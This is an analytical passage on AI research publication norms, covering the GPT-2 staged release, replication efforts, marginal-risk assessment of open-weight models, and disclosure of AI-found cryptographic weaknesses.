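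Researchers often add that if they do not publish something, another group soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible way to choose a norm, since otherwise every laboratory could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But a researcher who expects others to publish regardless of the norm could still object that withholding a result would lose them credit and delay its publication by only a few weeks.

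Publication helps attackers only if they are also able to apply what they read. Some publications contain everything that an attack needs, while others are useful only to people with money and further expertise. Defenders, too, benefit only if they can apply the information and did not already know it. In AI the defenders are often large companies such as Facebook, which employ many researchers and are among the most likely to make a discovery independently, so publication may add little to what they know. Knowledge of an attack also does not always help with defence. For example, knowing how to design a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

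The last factors are whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Programmers can often repair software within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

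Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI often exploits habits that, like locks, are hard to replace. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people trust a familiar voice. That trust cannot be removed with a software patch, and it is useful enough that losing it would be harmful. Software that recognises AI output may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that the articles left after filtering by their detector were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for fake voices might also require companies to monitor ordinary calls and tolerate false alarms.

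They tentatively concluded that publishing harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples and had no measurements like RAND's. They also left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a reader could accept the whole analysis and still favour openness. Their own position is also relevant, by the same standard that applies to open-model companies. Both worked at a centre for the governance of AI, and they thanked the Open Philanthropy Project for funding.

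Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, an organisation that teaches machine learning to the public, had made the same comparison a year earlier without reaching a firm view. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) likened releasing the full model without warning to publishing a software flaw before anyone could prepare, and did not want to promote a norm that this was acceptable. He estimated that building a copy would cost around $100,000 and take at least a couple of months, which gave people a little time.

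But Howard also saw a disadvantage in withholding the model. He thought the most serious threat was a foreign power, which could easily spend $100,000 to copy it, while small organisations that might build defences could not afford to. He expected malicious use to come sooner if OpenAI released the model and defences to be weaker if it did not, and wrote that he did not know which choice was right. He had helped to develop the methods behind such models and valued sharing them, so his willingness to describe the harm of release is some evidence of his sincerity. One weakness in his comparison is that a software company uses the delay to write a patch, whereas nobody had an equivalent task to finish before the full GPT-2 came out.

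### Marginal risk

As open-weight models spread, the debate came to centre on what attackers could do without them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what closed models and older technology already make possible. They set out six steps for assessing this risk, adapted from how security engineers analyse threats, and worked through two examples.

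| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, find flaws faster | People alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one automated service made over 100,000 images |
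| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and reward people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | No known successful attack using open models | Documented victims; users need less skill and can target particular people |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use models too and have better access to their own systems | Difficult, as the models run on laptops and phones |
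| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep the better tools and use them | Misuse of models already released will continue |

They judged the added risk low in the first example and considerable in the second. They then applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They wrote that a study with gaps was not necessarily wrong, but could not show by itself that open models had increased the danger. Such gaps do not show that open models are safe either. The framework does not settle whether evidence should come from those who want limits or from those who want a release that nobody can reverse. A reader's answer will depend on whether they expect new technology to be harmless or dangerous.

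The 25 authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and the Open Source Initiative, which all had an interest in openness. They did report a serious harm from open models, which suggests that they had not designed the framework to clear open models of blame. But they also thought it generally infeasible to stop image models from spreading, so reporting this harm did not commit their employers to withholding much. They acknowledged that the method does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot detect dangers nobody has thought of. The low rating for software flaws was also provisional, since it assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

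Critics have focused on the choice of baseline. If each new model raises the risk of some harm by 5% compared with the models already available, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases together raise the risk by about 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned of this "boiling frog" problem, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advised against judging an open-weight release by comparison with earlier ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they are comparing a model with a world that lacks modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Its review of company policies found them inconsistent on this.

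The problem extends beyond supporters of openness. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicated that they consider competitors' models when assessing risk. A company could therefore weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that there are only three to ten leading developers, so if together they create an unacceptable risk, such as a real chance of human extinction, a third or a tenth of that risk is still unacceptable.

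These criticisms concern how people use marginal risk. They don't refute the basic comparison, since nobody can tell what a release changes without knowing what was possible before. A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would keep small increases in risk from being overlooked, but it would also count dangers against a new model even when withholding it could no longer prevent them. Developers could report comparisons with both a fixed baseline and existing tools. Tse and colleagues found in November 2026 that most evaluations still made no systematic comparison with existing tools.

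Supporters of openness also object that risk assessments focus too much on the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points to defences elsewhere, such as content moderation by social media companies and suppliers' control over the ingredients of weapons. This is a fair reply to Shevlane and Dafoe where such defences work, but a weaker one where they would have to be in place before the release and are not.

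### Cryptographers and the government, around 1980 and in 2026

Cryptographers have had to decide whether to publish new ways to protect messages and, more recently, new ways to attack them. Until the 1970s, governments did most serious cryptographic research in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a practical version, RSA, a year later. British government cryptographers had made the same discoveries a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997, but this delayed public knowledge only briefly because other researchers found and published the same ideas.

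The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, feared that open research would damage its work. Its director, Bobby Inman, wanted the agency to see papers before publication. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA, which could request changes but not require them. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented, arguing that restraints would damage research that civilians needed. He had reason to distrust them because the government had briefly placed one of his own inventions under a secrecy order in 1978.

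Some researchers cooperated with the voluntary scheme and others ignored it. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed. A reviewer then passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. One person who rejects a voluntary system can therefore make it fail, and those who comply with it can be as self-interested as those who defy it.

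Public-key cryptography went on to protect online commerce, and the episode is a good argument for letting academics publish. But most of the work the NSA wanted to review was defensive for the public. Publishing a cipher gives people a tool to protect themselves, and scrutiny improves it. It does not follow that researchers should publish an attack on a cipher that millions of people already use.

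In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Publication let others check the work. A complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check because, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted, welcomed the timing because the world was still choosing and adopting new ciphers.

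By late November, people were speculating that AI companies had found results too dangerous to publish. Cook (2026) gave a reason to doubt this in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*. A week later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

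The weaknesses do not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, so a fix already exists, but adopting it is slow. The two companies expected to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, even after bringing the work forward by years. In terms of the worked example, this flaw takes many months to fix, and immediate publication would give attackers all of that time. Anthropic's decisions in July and December are consistent with a single rule of publishing attacks on systems that nobody uses and withholding attacks on systems that people depend on.

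The arrangement still differs from coordinated disclosure. The companies set no date for publishing their methods, and they reported to a government whose agencies may want to use such weaknesses themselves. Herr and colleagues described the United States' formal procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws or keep them for spying.

Partial secrecy also caused confusion. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reported that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a notice from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The article objected that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*,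 reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before the joint statement. She supported caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to prepare. But she opposed slowing research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she benefits from public confidence in the field.

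Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay to defend continuing their research. They did not mention her argument that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open inquiry and independent review, which is harder to reconcile with withholding methods indefinitely. By withholding the methods, the companies lost some scientific credit but also kept competitors from gaining a valuable ability. Setting a date to release the methods, after most users have moved to the new standards, would be better evidence that the companies withheld them for safety.

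## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In 2019, OpenAI had a new language model called GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word of a text and could use this ability to write. OpenAI released it in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, because it feared that people would misuse the largest. Several other groups built similar models during those months, and each had to decide whether to follow OpenAI's example. The case therefore offers evidence of what researchers did as well as what they said.

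### What OpenAI released and withheld

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, describes GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, chosen by following links that Reddit users had posted and others had upvoted. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. About half of its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical subjects. Its design was close to that of OpenAI's previous model, but it had more than ten times the parameters and training data.

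OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest GPT-2 model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

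In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the policy again within six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second model.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Larger models could produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many groups could already train a similar model |
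| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | No misuse found so far, and several useful applications |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | Only slightly more convincing than the previous model, and no strong evidence of misuse |

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger models with selected partners under contract. The four it named were Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. They studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and how to detect its output. Most other researchers had to wait for the public releases.

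### What OpenAI's staff hoped to achieve

Shevlane interviewed some of the people involved and gave them pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI, recalled that staff became more worried as they experimented with the model. Colleagues told him not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. That winter he sat in an airport generating false news about Theresa May with the model and was alarmed by how good it had become.

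Cameron also described the decision as partly symbolic. He expected fast progress and thought researchers should change their publication habits now, when doing so would "seem like a big joke", so that they would be ready when it mattered. Competition influenced the decision too. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed generating realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a similar design. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to release such a model without much caution, and they wanted to shape the discussion first.

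OpenAI was open about wanting to set a precedent, and its announcement expressed the hope that GPT-2 would serve as a case study. If OpenAI wanted practice, a model of modest danger was a sensible choice, and evidence that GPT-2 was harmless would not show that the practice was useless. But speaking first also brought OpenAI attention and influence, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. The interviews are not enough to separate these motives, particularly because the staff were explaining their own decision after the event.

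### The case for and against release

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an essay on each side. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, one of the magazine's editors and a language researcher at Stanford, distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Zhang argued that governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them does not protect anyone from fallout, but that deception loses much of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave almost everyone the same ability, and he thought society had coped by becoming more sceptical.

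Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's showcase story, about a herd of unicorns, gave the animals a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. He later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the showcase. His other arguments did not depend on the samples. He argued that open code lets researchers build on one another's work and check extraordinary claims, and he feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI if it stopped sharing.

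Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of public support for a cause. Fake comments sent to an American regulator about internet rules had been easy to recognise because nearly all followed the same template. With GPT-2, one person could easily produce thousands of comments that all looked different.

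Zelikman thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people rely on words far more than on pictures to communicate. He considered how people might adapt to a flood of false text. Websites could verify every user, but this would threaten anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trusted, but open forums would stop working. They could write longer and more complex posts, but better models would soon imitate those too.

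Zelikman also answered critics who called GPT-2 a minor advance. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, it reduced perplexity from 99 to 8.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words left for a model to choose from, and people score between 1 and 2. Zelikman accepted that the improvement came mostly from more data and computing power, but thought it was useful to know how much these could achieve.

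The two writers disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. Zelikman would have preferred a delay of some months to an indefinite refusal if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would use the time. He expected someone to copy the model within months and admitted that the governments and companies with most to gain could build their own, but he still wanted the field to practise on a low-stakes example. He wrote that he had consistently leaned towards release before this case.

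Zhang's public-awareness argument supports demonstrating the technology more than releasing the full weights. He replied that open models reach people who never read research announcements. But in spring 2019 the developer Adam King built a website where anyone could try the smaller GPT-2 models, so the public could see what the technology did while OpenAI withheld the largest one. Zelikman's argument has a different weakness. The harms he described would come from any cheap text generator, so withholding one model could only postpone them.

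### Four attempts to match GPT-2

Other researchers soon tested whether OpenAI could keep such a model scarce. Shevlane followed four projects, all of which used Google's cloud computing service.

| Project | Announced in 2019 | Computing used | What its makers shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Late May | Two weeks on 256 processor cores | Training code, smaller generators and detectors at once; the largest generator to researchers on request, then to everyone in September |
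| Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | June | Worth about $43,000 | He kept the full-size model private |
| OpenGPT-2, two students at Brown University | 22 August | Worth about $500,000, much of it wasted | The full-size model |
| CTRL, Salesforce | September | Google's specialised chips | The full-size model and code |

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover as a way to study machine-written propaganda before it became common. Given a headline, a publication and a date, Grover wrote a matching article. When adapted to detect its own articles, it was 92% accurate, compared with 73% for the best other detector. The team concluded that researchers should publish strong generators because they make the best detectors. The 92% figure depended on training the detector on 5,000 of Grover's articles, and a defender facing a new attacker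 might have far fewer examples.

Rowan Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of a smaller GPT-2, without the weights or any way to change how it chose words. Partly for this reason, the group built its own model, Grover. Zellers thought that keeping such models from researchers was the greatest danger, but he did not publish the largest Grover at once because he did not want to "rub people the wrong way". Instead, when researchers emailed him, he looked up their names on Google and then sent them the model. This was a weak check, but he was partly following a policy he disagreed with.

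Leahy had no experience with models of this design. He spent about 200 hours on his copy and found that OpenAI's published code gave him most of what he needed. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and GPT-2's reputation as dangerous made copying it more attractive. In June he announced that he would publish his model unless someone changed his mind.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called Leahy and described how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy took the risk more seriously afterwards but still intended to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that its staged release could help establish a norm of caution, so that laboratories would not feel pressure to release more dangerous systems before making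 them safe. Leahy changed his mind and kept the model private.

Leahy's decision not to release his model is some of the best evidence in the case that an argument, rather than self-interest, could change someone's behaviour. He had already won attention for his copy and could have won more by releasing it. But his great admiration for the institute may have helped to persuade him, and his model also turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and would have succeeded with more data and time.

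Brown students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released the first full-size model that performed about as well as GPT-2. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but had not obtained access, and they also wanted a public model that others could compare their work with. They used their title, *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, to point out how easily an attacker could do the same. The first of the ten versions they trained was the best. Gokaslan estimated that a patient person could replicate the model for less than $10,000.

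In 2019 Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that let users choose the style of the text, such as that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be of much use to propagandists, and CTRL removed that reason for thinking such models safe. *CTRL* (2019) defended the release on the grounds of openness and the need for others to replicate the results, and said that voluntary moratoriums had a poor historical record. Before the release, Salesforce's researchers considered possible misuses and asked experts at the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and charities together, to review their plans. They added a code of conduct but acknowledged that it had no legal force. None of these steps required them to withhold anything, and they did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

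Google's role makes it harder to explain these releases by principle alone. A Google programme gave Leahy and the Brown students free computing, and the Grover and CTRL papers acknowledge help from Google staff. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted more papers to feature its chips, because researchers who build on a model trained on those chips may have to pay to use them. Gokaslan also said the head of the programme asked the students to release their model quietly. The students could still have sincerely believed in openness, even though they depended on a company that expected to profit from it.

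### Those who followed OpenAI's example

Many groups that could have released a large model did not. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company publicly committed to open-source AI, decided not to release a larger model before OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that releasing first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI overestimated the danger of fake news but followed its policy out of respect for colleagues.

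Courtesy may have mattered less to others. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. It published the code, which helped customers use its chips, but withheld the weights. Cameron believed that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Shevlane also noted that large companies can review papers before publication and overrule their researchers, while universities have little power to do so. Compliance with OpenAI's policy is therefore no better evidence of principle than the releases that undermined it.

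Like the NSA's voluntary scheme for cryptography papers, the policy could fail if a single group defected. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups can build a model and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the model would probably become public even though, on average, nine of the ten groups would withhold it.

### What researchers measured

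OpenAI's partners at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported average scores out of 10 of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. It took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But that comparison leaves out the larger increase that came with the 774-million-parameter model, released in August.

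In another Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist might, so the figure does not describe the model's unaided output. Similarly, when Grover rewrote human propaganda, the propaganda's average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3, although readers rated Grover's ordinary news below that of human journalists. These studies measured whether readers found the text believable, not whether it changed their opinions.

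OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. If 1% of a million articles were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, it would flag 9,500 machine-written articles and 49,500 human-written ones. About five of every six flagged articles would therefore be human-written. OpenAI thought that a practical system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. With that accuracy on both kinds of text, about 9% of the flagged articles would be human-written.

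The Middlebury team trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code written for the purpose and no actual cases.

Shevlane estimated that the policy delayed malicious users' access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. Grover appeared near the beginning of this period and CTRL near the end. An assistant professor at New York University had told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. The first public full-size copy of similar quality took six months, so the delay was short, but critics were wrong to call it completely futile.

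### What the absence of visible harm can show

OpenAI may have found no misuse because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. This fits the views of the researcher who persuaded Leahy, and who expected little direct harm despite supporting the policy, and of critics who thought the text too unreliable to be useful. But the delay may also have given people time to prepare, or misuse may have gone unnoticed.

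The evidence that people used the delay to prepare is mixed. Journalists and the public learned about machine-written text, and several teams studied how to detect it. However, OpenAI released the full model while warning that its detector was not accurate enough to work alone. In April 2019, one of Cameron's colleagues told him that they were far from having enough research to make good decisions. The policy contributed to this shortage by giving few outsiders access to the larger models. Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

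*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, suggests that an independent board could decide who gets early access during a staged release. Researchers would then not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Such a board would have answered some of the objections to OpenAI's choice of partners, but not those of researchers who wanted to download the weights without having to request access.

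Monitoring was also weak. OpenAI could read public forums but could not observe private use, and anyone posting fake comments had good reason to hide it. The first comparable full-size copy had been public for less than eleven weeks when OpenAI reported in November. A stronger test would have been for social media companies to estimate the amount of machine-written text on their platforms before and after each release. Without that comparison, the lack of known misuse is only modest evidence that the risk was exaggerated and almost no evidence that the delay prevented harm.

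The policy had clearer effects as a precedent. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been very useful for a model so easy to copy, but that other laboratories would now see it as an option. In early 2020 Google withheld the weights of a chatbot, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft kept those of a much larger language model private. Such models were also commercially valuable, so caution may not have been the only reason for withholding them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a later attempt at staged release by Stability AI, which in 2022 offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

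## What researchers said in interviews about holding models back

Between 2019 and 2021, while OpenAI was trying out limits on GPT-2 and then GPT-3, Shevlane asked AI researchers what they thought of holding models back. Some critics of staged release believed that knowledge always benefits society, while others believed that governments must prevent misuse because scientists cannot. Others feared that public alarm would damage science, and some wanted society to share in the decision. Shevlane thought that some of these arguments were convenient for the people who made them.

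### Who took part

Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with 37 people, and most lasted about an hour. Some interviewees worked at universities and others at company laboratories. He met some at conferences and found others by sending bulk emails to people who had written conference papers. He also collected thousands of Twitter posts, sorted his material by theme and gave most interviewees pseudonyms.

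Most of the people he emailed never replied. He thought those who did were probably unusually interested in AI risk or publication. A few refused because they did not think about such questions and preferred to get on with their research. Some interviewees seemed to see him almost as a journalist and defended the field's habits. He described the four views without counting how many people held each, so the interviews show which arguments researchers used but not how common each argument was.

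Shevlane had interests of his own, all of which he disclosed in the thesis. He worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and, near the end of his doctorate, received some money from the Long-term Future Fund. In April 2022, after finishing a draft but before making his last additions, he joined DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Four of his interviewees worked for DeepMind or elsewhere in Alphabet.

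### Whether a model is knowledge or a tool

"Heydan", the most senior researcher at a large company laboratory, could not think of a model that would do more harm than good. Heydan said that even Einstein and other pioneers of nuclear physics thought their work had been good for the world, because knowledge is a net benefit. Shevlane pointed out that Einstein had called signing a letter in favour of an American atomic bomb the "one great mistake" of his life.

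There are good reasons to treat a model as knowledge. Weights are useful for checking results, and many AI researchers try to understand intelligence by building it. "Jessie", who worked at Google, said that a government that invests in AI has to educate people, and that education usually weakens totalitarian rule.

Shevlane replied that building a model is not the same as understanding it. One interviewee described the inside of a model as a huge array of numbers nobody can interpret. Of 1,449 papers submitted to a major conference in 2019, only about ten tried to explain how models work. Models also have practical uses, some of them oppressive. Facial recognition software may help a dictator who might be threatened by knowledge of his government's crimes. When Shevlane asked three researchers how much AI research could help with surveillance, one said probably all of it, another said over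 half and the third called it "part and parcel" of the field.

Shevlane concluded that a model is both information and a tool, which makes partial publication difficult. A model has no separate harmful part to remove, unlike a report, where an author can leave out a dangerous detail. Microsoft released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that retrieves its replies because it feared the replies would be offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything. Structured access avoids this problem because the developer can restrict particular uses.

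Classing a model as a tool and a paper as knowledge does not settle whether either is safe to release. Connor Leahy, the student who had withheld his copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that almost all the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper. He thought it had shown other laboratories that much larger models would work. OpenAI delayed its papers on this subject but still published them, while withholding the weights. An OpenAI employee acknowledged that researchers who write such papers have a career interest in publishing them. Supporters of limits can therefore also find it convenient to treat only the model as dangerous.

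### Whether scientists are powerless

"Sam", an American doctoral student, thought that researchers should explain the risks they create but that society should find the solutions, since researchers are not experts in economics or regulation. "Frankie", another researcher, said that misuse has to be stopped at the point where people use the model, which the research community does not control. "Noel", a professor who also worked for a large technology company, said that someone could stab a person in the eye with a pen. Noel argued that even a bomb is not inherently more suited to harm than a pen, because the effects of any technology depend on the society that uses it.

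Governments can punish misuse and be voted out, but nobody elected OpenAI. "Cameron", the senior OpenAI member who had worried about GPT-2, partly agreed, telling Shevlane that small companies should not be making these decisions but had to while there were no decent rules.

Shevlane answered that researchers are powerless partly because they release their models, and that structured access would give them some control. He argued that it would also help governments, because inspectors can check one provider more easily than search for thousands of users. The draft of the European AI Act he examined placed duties on "providers", and he thought a research group that gave its model away would escape those duties. The 2025 code of practice also covers developers of open models, which suggests that lawmakers can at least partly close that gap.

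His answer applies better to companies than to students. OpenAI could pay for computers and staff to monitor GPT-3. A doctoral student like Sam could publish a model or withhold it, but probably could not run a monitored service.

### "Someone else will build it"

"Elliot", a doctoral student at a large Canadian laboratory, expected all of their work to be "pretty harmful" but continued because they thought someone else would do it otherwise. Shevlane heard similar arguments about GPT-2, which critics said was too easy to copy for a delayed release to achieve anything.

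This argument draws a conclusion about one's own responsibility from a prediction about other people, and the prediction may be true without supporting the conclusion. Suppose that misuse of a model would do 10 units of harm a month and that another group will release a similar model in five months. Releasing the first model now adds 50 units of harm. The second group's release limits the harm that the first group causes but does not eliminate it. A critic can reply that the monthly harm is tiny, but that is a claim about how dangerous the model is, not how easily others can copy it.

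The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If every group releases its model because it expects the others to, they will all have been right, even though any of them could have chosen differently. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* cites open-source software for making fake videos as a case where people may come to see safety controls as futile.

Someone who sincerely objects to limits because models are easy to copy should be more willing to accept them when copying is hard. GPT-3 was harder to copy than GPT-2, since it was much more expensive to train and no similar model was openly available when Shevlane wrote his account. Asking the same critics about both models would have shown whether their objections depended on how easily others could copy a model.

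The prediction has become more accurate since then. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 open-weight models and their developers have grown in number faster than closed models and their developers, and that the performance gap has narrowed. Many developers can now truthfully say that a model similar to theirs is already public. The developer of the most capable open model cannot say this, and the others can only because someone released a similar model before them.

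### The paper that accompanied CTRL

Three Salesforce researchers, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), made the argument from powerlessness in *Pretrained AI Models*, an academic paper on how to govern language models that they published alongside their own model, CTRL. They argued that self-regulation was inadequate because AI researchers compete for the best scores on shared tests, and the momentum of this competition makes it hard to stop and judge risks objectively. They also noted that OpenAI had limited only the distribution of GPT-2, not its research, and that news of a success can spur rivals more than a detailed description of the method.

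Varshney and colleagues emphasised what users do with a model after its release. Ford built the Model T as a passenger car, but American farmers used it to power butter churns and saws. Within a year of BERT's release, other people had adapted the Google language model to medicine and patent law. Someone had also turned an image model into an app that made fake nude pictures of women. Varshney and colleagues estimated that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, while adapting BERT to a set of reading questions cost about $3. Rules aimed only at the original developers would therefore not cover much of what happens later.

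Shevlane read the paper as a more scholarly version of the claim that laboratories need not limit what they publish. He thought its reasoning was arguably circular, because researchers said they could not restrain themselves and then used this to justify a release. An OpenAI employee drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in cost, arguing that the few groups that can afford to train a large model are in a strong position to influence its use and lose that position when they give the weights away.

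Shevlane was only partly fair to the paper. He said it did not explain how to extend governance to users, but it briefly proposes codes of conduct, ethical reviews, responsibility shared between developers and users, and monitoring after release, as regulators do with medicines. It also accepts that rules made in advance against expected misuse may be prudent. The three researchers disclaimed any strong normative position and did not write that a laboratory may release whatever it likes.

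But their argument also applies to their own company, because competition would keep researchers from judging objectively when to publish as well as when to hold back. The paper recommends involving a broad range of people instead, and Salesforce said it had done something like this for CTRL.

### Whether society took part in the decision

The CTRL paper presents Salesforce's consultation with the Partnership on AI as an alternative to self-governance. It says the Partnership's experts drew on values from across society. The idea is attractive because people a technology may harm have a claim to be heard before its release.

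Shevlane interviewed a member of the Partnership's staff and found that its many partner organisations had taken no part. The staff had given Salesforce a list of questions, such as why the researchers might, a year later, regret publishing. Salesforce worked out its answers with its own ethics team and sent back a summary. It told Shevlane the answers were confidential, and it had asked the Partnership's staff to sign confidentiality agreements. The staff did not recommend the release and asked Salesforce to make clearer that it had consulted only them.

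Shevlane called Salesforce's engagement with society theatrical and described it as private, structured self-reflection. Salesforce had said that releasing CTRL would "foster transparency", but nobody could learn from the weights how the company had made its decision. OpenAI's process was not democratic either, since the company chose its own research partners and set the timetable. The Salesforce case casts doubt on the company's claim to have consulted society, but not on the value of consulting it.

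### Public alarm as a threat to science

The public can share in decisions about risk only if someone tells it what the risks are, but researchers complained when OpenAI did so. One wrote on Twitter that reporters could not resist a story about scary AI, and objected that OpenAI had gone to the press before going to other academics. Another agreed with withholding GPT-2 but thought OpenAI had explained the decision badly and to the wrong audience.

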